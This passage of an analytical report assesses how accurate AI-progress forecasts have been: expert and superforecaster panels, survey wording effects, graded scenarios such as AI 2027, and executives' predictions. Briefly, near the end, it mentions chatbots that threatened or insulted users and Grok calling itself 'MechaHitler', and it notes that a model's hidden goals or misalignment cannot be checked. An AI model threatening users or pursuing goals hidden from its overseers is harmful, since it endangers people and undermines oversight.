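Todd ranks AI experts ahead of superforecasters and the public overall, though all three groups underestimated the pace of progress and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. On four AI milestones, including the Olympiad medal, experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, while superforecasters assigned 9.7%.

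Those milestones were only a small part of the tournament. Across all the questions resolved by 2025, neither group was clearly more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also notes that forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they don't underestimate every technology. Superforecasters tend to assume that things will change slowly, which usually helps their geopolitical forecasts but made their forecasts of the AI milestones less accurate.

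Superforecasters seem to have adjusted their forecasts. By spring 2026 their median dates were earlier than the experts' for both the eight-hour horizon and AGI. The institute had also asked the panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. Todd's ranking therefore describes forecasts made up to 2025 better than current ones, and he chose which forecasts to compare. The public has more consistently expected slow progress, and its median date for the eight-hour horizon was 2037.

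In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to descriptions of this forecast as "bullish" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* then reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by mid-2026.

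Good Judgment has a commercial reason to dispute this, but its objection is fair. It points out in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, so the benchmark compares new AI with old human forecasts. Matching those scores also wouldn't show that AI forecasts better than people. Even so, the projected date of 2028 now looks too late.

### Why were the forecasts too slow?

The calculation from LEAP's time-horizon medians suggests that many panellists relied on an older trend. Todd says he often deliberately chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster one would last. That was reasonable at the time, since short bursts of growth often fade. By April 2026 the faster trend was two years old, and the case for discounting it was much weaker.

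Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys were also slow to revise their forecasts at first. AI Impacts reports that their forecast date for human-level AI moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022. It then fell by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

Todd also made the mistake of thinking in percentage points when progress at low scores was closer to doubling. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 10% in six months. After another year, it would reach 20% if it kept gaining five points every six months, but 40% if it kept doubling.

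Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so the failure rate is a more useful measure near the top of a scale. By that measure, the SWE-bench Verified forecast looks worse than a seven-point error. The best model was failing 28% of the problems when respondents made their forecasts. They expected the best model a year later to fail 12%, a cut of more than half, but the failure rate fell by only a third, to 19%. Some respondents had assumed that scores rise quickly once they start climbing and had forecast a score close to the benchmark's practical ceiling.

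Question wording can shift answers by more than any of this. AI Impacts asks some people when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. The first implies something very close to the second, yet in 2023 the median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Respondents are assigned a wording at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of researcher. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a subtler variation, in which some respondents estimate the probability of a milestone by a given year and others estimate the year by which it reaches a given probability.

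Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts combine survey answers by fitting a curve through each person's few answers and merging the curves into one, and that both steps involve judgement. If a researcher gives an AI milestone a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060, the estimated chance by 2045 depends on the curve the analyst chose.

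A wording problem also emerged in LEAP in November 2025. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, pointed out that panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030.

The share of the panel that a panellist expects to choose rapid progress can differ from the probability they give it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and thinks 70% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 3% would choose it mistakenly if it didn't. The expected share is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3%, or about 23%. Another panellist could give the same answer while being certain that progress won't be rapid, if they expected 23% of the panel to choose it mistakenly. The discussion under *Introducing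 LEAP* shows that the Forecasting Research Institute accepted this point and corrected its report.

LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, but that date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date around 2057.

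Respondents also have little to lose by being wrong. AI Impacts pays researchers regardless of their answers, and its survey takes about 15 minutes. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the results as rough estimates. Some of AI Digest's respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is roughly the maximum possible, and Todd calls his own LEAP forecasts "rushed". Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, so it probably reduced accuracy by making people rely on whatever number was in front of them, such as the outdated revenue figure.

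### How many independent misses?

Most of these errors arose because companies learned to train reasoning models, and scores in maths, programming and hacking then rose faster than before. If progress had returned to its earlier pace in 2025, many of the forecasts that now look too slow would have been about right, and Todd might have ranked the groups differently.

Epoch AI notes that results on the AI Digest benchmarks tend to rise together. Nobody has measured how closely the forecast errors are correlated, but if the correlation between errors on any two of the five benchmarks were 0.6, the five would provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent questions. Adding respondents doesn't help, because they are all forecasting the same outcomes. Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. About 77% of these contained the true value, which is close to the target, but the rate varied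 from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. With only seven outcomes, one more surprise like revenue would have made the same respondents look overconfident.

The tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI, and they answered in 2022, before the faster trend began, so the error is not confined to one year or one group of respondents. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a second AI Digest survey, which will soon add another year of results. More varied evidence will come later from the tournament's questions for 2030, which include wind energy, disease outbreaks and nuclear weapons. The institute plans to use them to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight.

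## How accurate have published scenarios and individual forecasts been?

Unlike survey panels, which answer questions that somebody else chose, scenario writers and company leaders choose their own claims, so anyone grading them must first decide what they predicted. *AI 2027* is the best test case because it contains many dated numbers, and both its authors and outsiders have graded it.

### How the authors grade *AI 2027*

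The authors convert each number into a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. The scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later, but OpenAI reached that valuation only in October, after six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a multiplier of 0.42. Lifland put the official score at 0.44 in the discussion under an article on the blog Second Thoughts. The valuation and revenue scores averaged about 0.8, so revenue must have scored about 1.16.

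| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
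| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The overall figure of 65% that Lifland and Kokotajlo published in February 2026 is an average across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. If all 15 predictions had counted equally, the mean would have been 75%, ten points higher, and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a good reason to average by category, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will do with it.

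METR's 80% time horizon scored 1.04 or 0.66, depending on which curve the authors compared it with. The 1.04 comes from a run of their April 2025 model that is typical of those reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 0.66 comes from the misdrawn graph they had shared with readers, whose curve rises faster in 2025. Ten months after publication, a score of 1.04 would mean that AI had reached the horizon the model's run reaches after 10.4 months, and 0.66 would mean that it had reached the horizon the misdrawn curve reaches after 6.6 months. The 1.04 is a better test of the model, though the 0.66 better tests what readers were shown.

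Neither score covers the steepest part of the curve. The scenario's schedule puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. METR's November results put the best models at about one working week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as in METR's 2025 data, the best models have an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. That is about four doublings short of the schedule, or more than a year behind at one doubling every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but a curve that keeps steepening can match events for a year and then prove much too steep.

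The worst score in February, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Second Thoughts argued that this was the scenario's most important component and that benchmarks and data centres had raised the average. Kokotajlo replied that the speedup had grown about as fast as expected but from a lower starting point, because the authors now thought they had overestimated it in April 2025. Suppose, as an invented example, that they had believed AI was speeding up research by 10% and would reach 30% by the end of the year, but later decided that it had started at 0% and reached 13%. The speedup would have grown by 3 of the expected 20 points if measured from the old starting point, a score of 15%, but by 13 points if measured from the corrected one, a score of 65%.

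Kokotajlo's reply is correct about the rate of growth, but a lower starting point still means AI has further to go. The measure has also been unstable, since by November the authors thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Revised scores

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

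Some of the improvement since February could come from a change in which predictions were graded. The August grading left out predictions whose dates had long passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of the clearest misses. That makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the February and August figures are not directly comparable.

Todd compares the scenario's revenue forecast of $38 billion for September 2026 with Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warns that the two companies' revenues are hard to compare because they account differently for some sales through cloud partners. But OpenAI expected to exceed $40 billion this year, so the scenario's figure was probably too low whichever company one uses. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined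 revenue at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Since most other measures were behind schedule, AI seems to be earning more money at a given level of ability than the scenario forecast.

According to Lifland, valuations had also caught up with the scenario by the spring. He cited reports that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion, compared with the scenario's figure of $1 trillion for April.

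In the August review, Lifland and colleagues thought the scenario's account of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding, was very accurate. They called its account of mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, "more of a miss". They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the security level that the scenario gives its leading company, because neither was secure against current AI agents.

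### Why outside graders disagree

In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the scenario was running about one month late. Readers looked at the same benchmarks and found it much further behind. These are three ways to score the SWE-bench Verified forecast:

| Method | Calculation | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' figures for mid-2025, on a straight line | 2.5 points gained out of an expected 13 | 0.19 |
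| A reader's comparison of monthly gains | 2 points a month instead of 3 | 0.67 |
| The outside check's comparison of dates | Nearly there after five months instead of four | 0.8 |

Much of the gap comes from disagreement about which scores to count. Lifland and Kokotajlo give Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 74.5%, while the outside check gives it 80%. The higher scores come from letting a model make many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. A one-month delay is also substantial for a forecast that was only about four months old.

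Scenarios can also be scored by counting correct predictions instead of measuring pace, but the score depends on which predictions are included. One public tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions and lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 that are confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track make up 51% of all the predictions, 61% of the testable ones, and 87% of those with a clear verdict. The tracker's keeper also noticed that most predictions about capabilities were late, while several about security and government had come true early.

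FutureSearch looked for parallels between the scenario and real events, and admitted that a story is hard to score this way. In its best example, the scenario describes a model that becomes a good hacker because of training meant to teach it coding and web browsing. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The scenario predicted a cause as well as an outcome, which makes a lucky match less likely.

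FutureSearch also draws looser parallels, such as one between the sidelining of "AI safety sympathizers" inside the fictional company and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Both involve politics and AI safety, but a reader in 2025 could not have predicted the second from the first. Someone who looks for resemblances after the event will find some in almost any detailed story. FutureSearch also notes that China had figured little in real events, unlike in the scenario.

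Even a perfect score for *AI 2027*'s predictions about 2025 and 2026 would do little to confirm its later ones. A reader of Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, with things carrying on normally until early 2027 in the first and AI suddenly taking over most office work in the second. Someone who rejects the second story may have expected much the same events as the first describes. If both sides gave the events of 2025 the same probability, those events are not evidence for either view. Lifland expects evidence that distinguishes the two views to appear before the second story begins, but thinks it will need careful interpretation.

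### Two earlier scenarios

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions for 2022–2024 from Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. The grader judged 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the last.

The evaluation also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every prediction Kokotajlo got wrong was rated at least 3 (speculative). Some of his correct predictions were specific, including the amount of computation in the largest training run of 2024. But the grader spent only about an hour on the 35 verdicts and relied mostly on intuition.

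Kokotajlo reviewed his essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that developers would turn text predictors into chatbots, then have them write notes to themselves before answering, and then build agents from them. He had wrongly expected companies to train those agents on games such as Diplomacy, and new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024.

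His largest errors were about society. He expected widespread AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups. He said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, but added that it might be as widespread as he predicted without anyone realising. That is possible, but a prediction deserves little credit if it could be called correct whether or not anyone saw the propaganda.

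*Situational Awareness* has a similar record. A mid-2026 scorecard rated three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track: those about model abilities, the growth of effective compute and the enormous investment in data centres. His prediction that open-source models would fade was rated wrong because the best of them were only three to six months behind. Two predictions, AGI by 2027 and a US government project to build it, were still open, and two were too early to judge.

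The wrong prediction matters because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding the companies' secrets assumes that secrecy would keep the technology from China. If China can have something nearly as good within months, secrecy achieves less. However, how wrong the prediction was depends on how one reads it. A narrower version still holds, because the very best models are still proprietary.

Another evaluation, in March 2026, listed revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion. His prediction was almost exactly right if he meant the leading companies combined, but revenue was still well short of it if he meant a single company. Claude did much of the work in both evaluations, so it was helping to grade forecasts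 about its own industry.

### Does technical skill carry over to politics?

Nardo (2026) bases an argument on the pattern in these three scenarios in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, published on 1 December. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over the market.) Nardo argues that some forecasters earned their reputations when the future of AI was mostly a technical question, by taking trend lines seriously even when they implied strange outcomes, and that politics, economics and culture will matter more from now on. No trend line shows how voters will respond to an AI disaster or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo adds that the AI Futures Project's models treat the political response as external to the models.

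This is a fair description of the models, whose dates since August have been based on the assumption that nobody slows development down. Nardo's claim that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 essay, even though its forecasts don't extend as far ahead, is less convincing. The wide ranges Nardo mentions come from forecasts published alongside the scenario, and the story itself is at least as detailed as the 2021 essay.

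Three scenarios, two of them by the same person, are a small sample. The annual State of AI Report (2026) offers another test, because it has ended each issue since 2018 with about ten predictions for the following year. It has graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. Its verdicts on the 2018–2024 predictions, where a partial success earns half a point, vary by subject:

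| Subject | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

Predictions about geopolitics did badly, as Nardo would expect, but those about policy did slightly better than those about research. Policy and geopolitics together scored 55%, against 62% for industry, research and hardware. The first group had only ten predictions, so one more correct prediction would have closed the gap. The record is compatible with Nardo's argument but gives it little support.

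Many of the misses were directionally right but had the wrong timing. In 2018, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. That counted as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. Other misses named the wrong company or predicted a takeover that never happened.

It is hard to judge skill from a hit rate of 48% because the predictions carry no probabilities. If the average prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, luck alone would have produced about 14 hits, and the actual 33 would be impressive, but at an average chance of 50%, luck would have produced about 35. The report says that most of its predictions were of unlikely events, which seems plausible, but it doesn't record how unlikely they were.

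### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also have a commercial interest in rapid progress. Their best-known forecast is from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and said that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it.

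Anthropic's chief executive didn't specify whose code he meant. That autumn The Information took him to mean all code everywhere and asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20–25% of the code that went into use. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) tested the more charitable reading, that he meant code at Anthropic. Seven months after the forecast, AI was writing nearer 50% of the code that staff merged into shared projects, although a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting throwaway scripts might have brought the company's total close to 90% too.

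Redwood Research took Amodei's forecast to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a squared error of 0.42. It expected success to take 9 to 15 months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the head of Claude Code said in January 2026, ten months after the forecast, that he had written no code himself for more than two months. This is evidence about individual engineers, not a company-wide average, but it suggests that Amodei was wrong by months rather than years.

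Redwood Research was more troubled by what happened after the prediction's deadline passed. Amodei said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He added only when pressed that this applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists repeated the first statement. A company that asks the public to trust its warnings about AI has particular reason to admit when a forecast fails. Anthropic also has a larger forecast still to be tested. It said in 2025 that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

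Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast fits that rule. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 doesn't, at least so far. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. Gary Marcus called a similar forecast by Schmidt "pure fantasy", but after the proofs of autumn 2026 Schmidt looks about right.

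### Do forecasters go easy on themselves?

Self-grading has not obviously inflated the marks for *AI 2027*. Its forecasters' own figure of 65% was harsher than the outside check that found the scenario only a month late, and they published a spreadsheet of their verdicts. Their discretion shows more in how they treat unfavourable results. Their biggest error in August was about public concern over AI, which had not grown at all in the survey they had chosen, and they responded by wondering whether they had chosen the wrong measure. They may have, but forecasters are less likely to question a measure that makes them look good.

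To limit this discretion, the State of AI Report never edits a prediction and publishes a reason for each verdict, but it still decides what counts as partly right. It graded its 2025 predictions as two hits, five partial successes and three misses. That is an accuracy of 20% if partial successes count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

Outside graders are not always independent either. FutureSearch contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, and the person who evaluated the 2021 essay changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.

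### Are people remembering only the successes?

When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten recommended it partly on the strength of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, written before he joined OpenAI. But if a thousand people publish forecasts and each has a 1% chance of looking brilliant by luck, about ten will, and those are the ones people will read. Less famous forecasters seldom receive this attention. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) begins with a "probably D" for the prediction that a post written by AI would become popular on LessWrong in 2022.

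The best answer to this objection is to ignore the forecast that made someone famous and grade the next one. Kokotajlo has done fairly well by that standard. *AI 2027* came out after people had singled him out, and he and his coauthors estimated that overall progress had been 70–90% as fast as it predicted. This is a weaker test than his earlier essay, because the graded predictions looked at most about a year and a half ahead instead of five years.

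Selection can also make forecasters look worse. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, while Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated it. Taylor collected notable public statements, which tend to come from people who expect something dramatic, whereas many of Todd's forecasts came from panels that had to answer even if they expected nothing unusual. One failed prediction in Taylor's collection was a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did that year, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, decades before most AI researchers had expected it.

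### Claims that are too vague to fail

One of the 35 predictions in the 2021 essay was that in 2022 "the hype is building", a claim that someone could probably have defended in any year. *AI 2027* has similar passages. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

The scenario also states that by late 2025 there are no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excludes behaviour that users encouraged, and users had partly encouraged Grok's behaviour, so the authors did not decide whether the prediction was correct.

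Forecasters can make their predictions testable by stating a task, a date and a probability. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including mathematics and video games, and names two tasks in each. It gives AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. If these probabilities are right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks. If it manages nine, the probabilities were probably too low, and if it manages only one, they were probably too high.

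The central claims of *AI 2027* are harder to grade. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading pointed out that they could score benchmarks and revenue precisely, but that nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The overall pace figure therefore doesn't cover whether AI systems are developing the goals they have in the story, and both of its endings depend on those goals.
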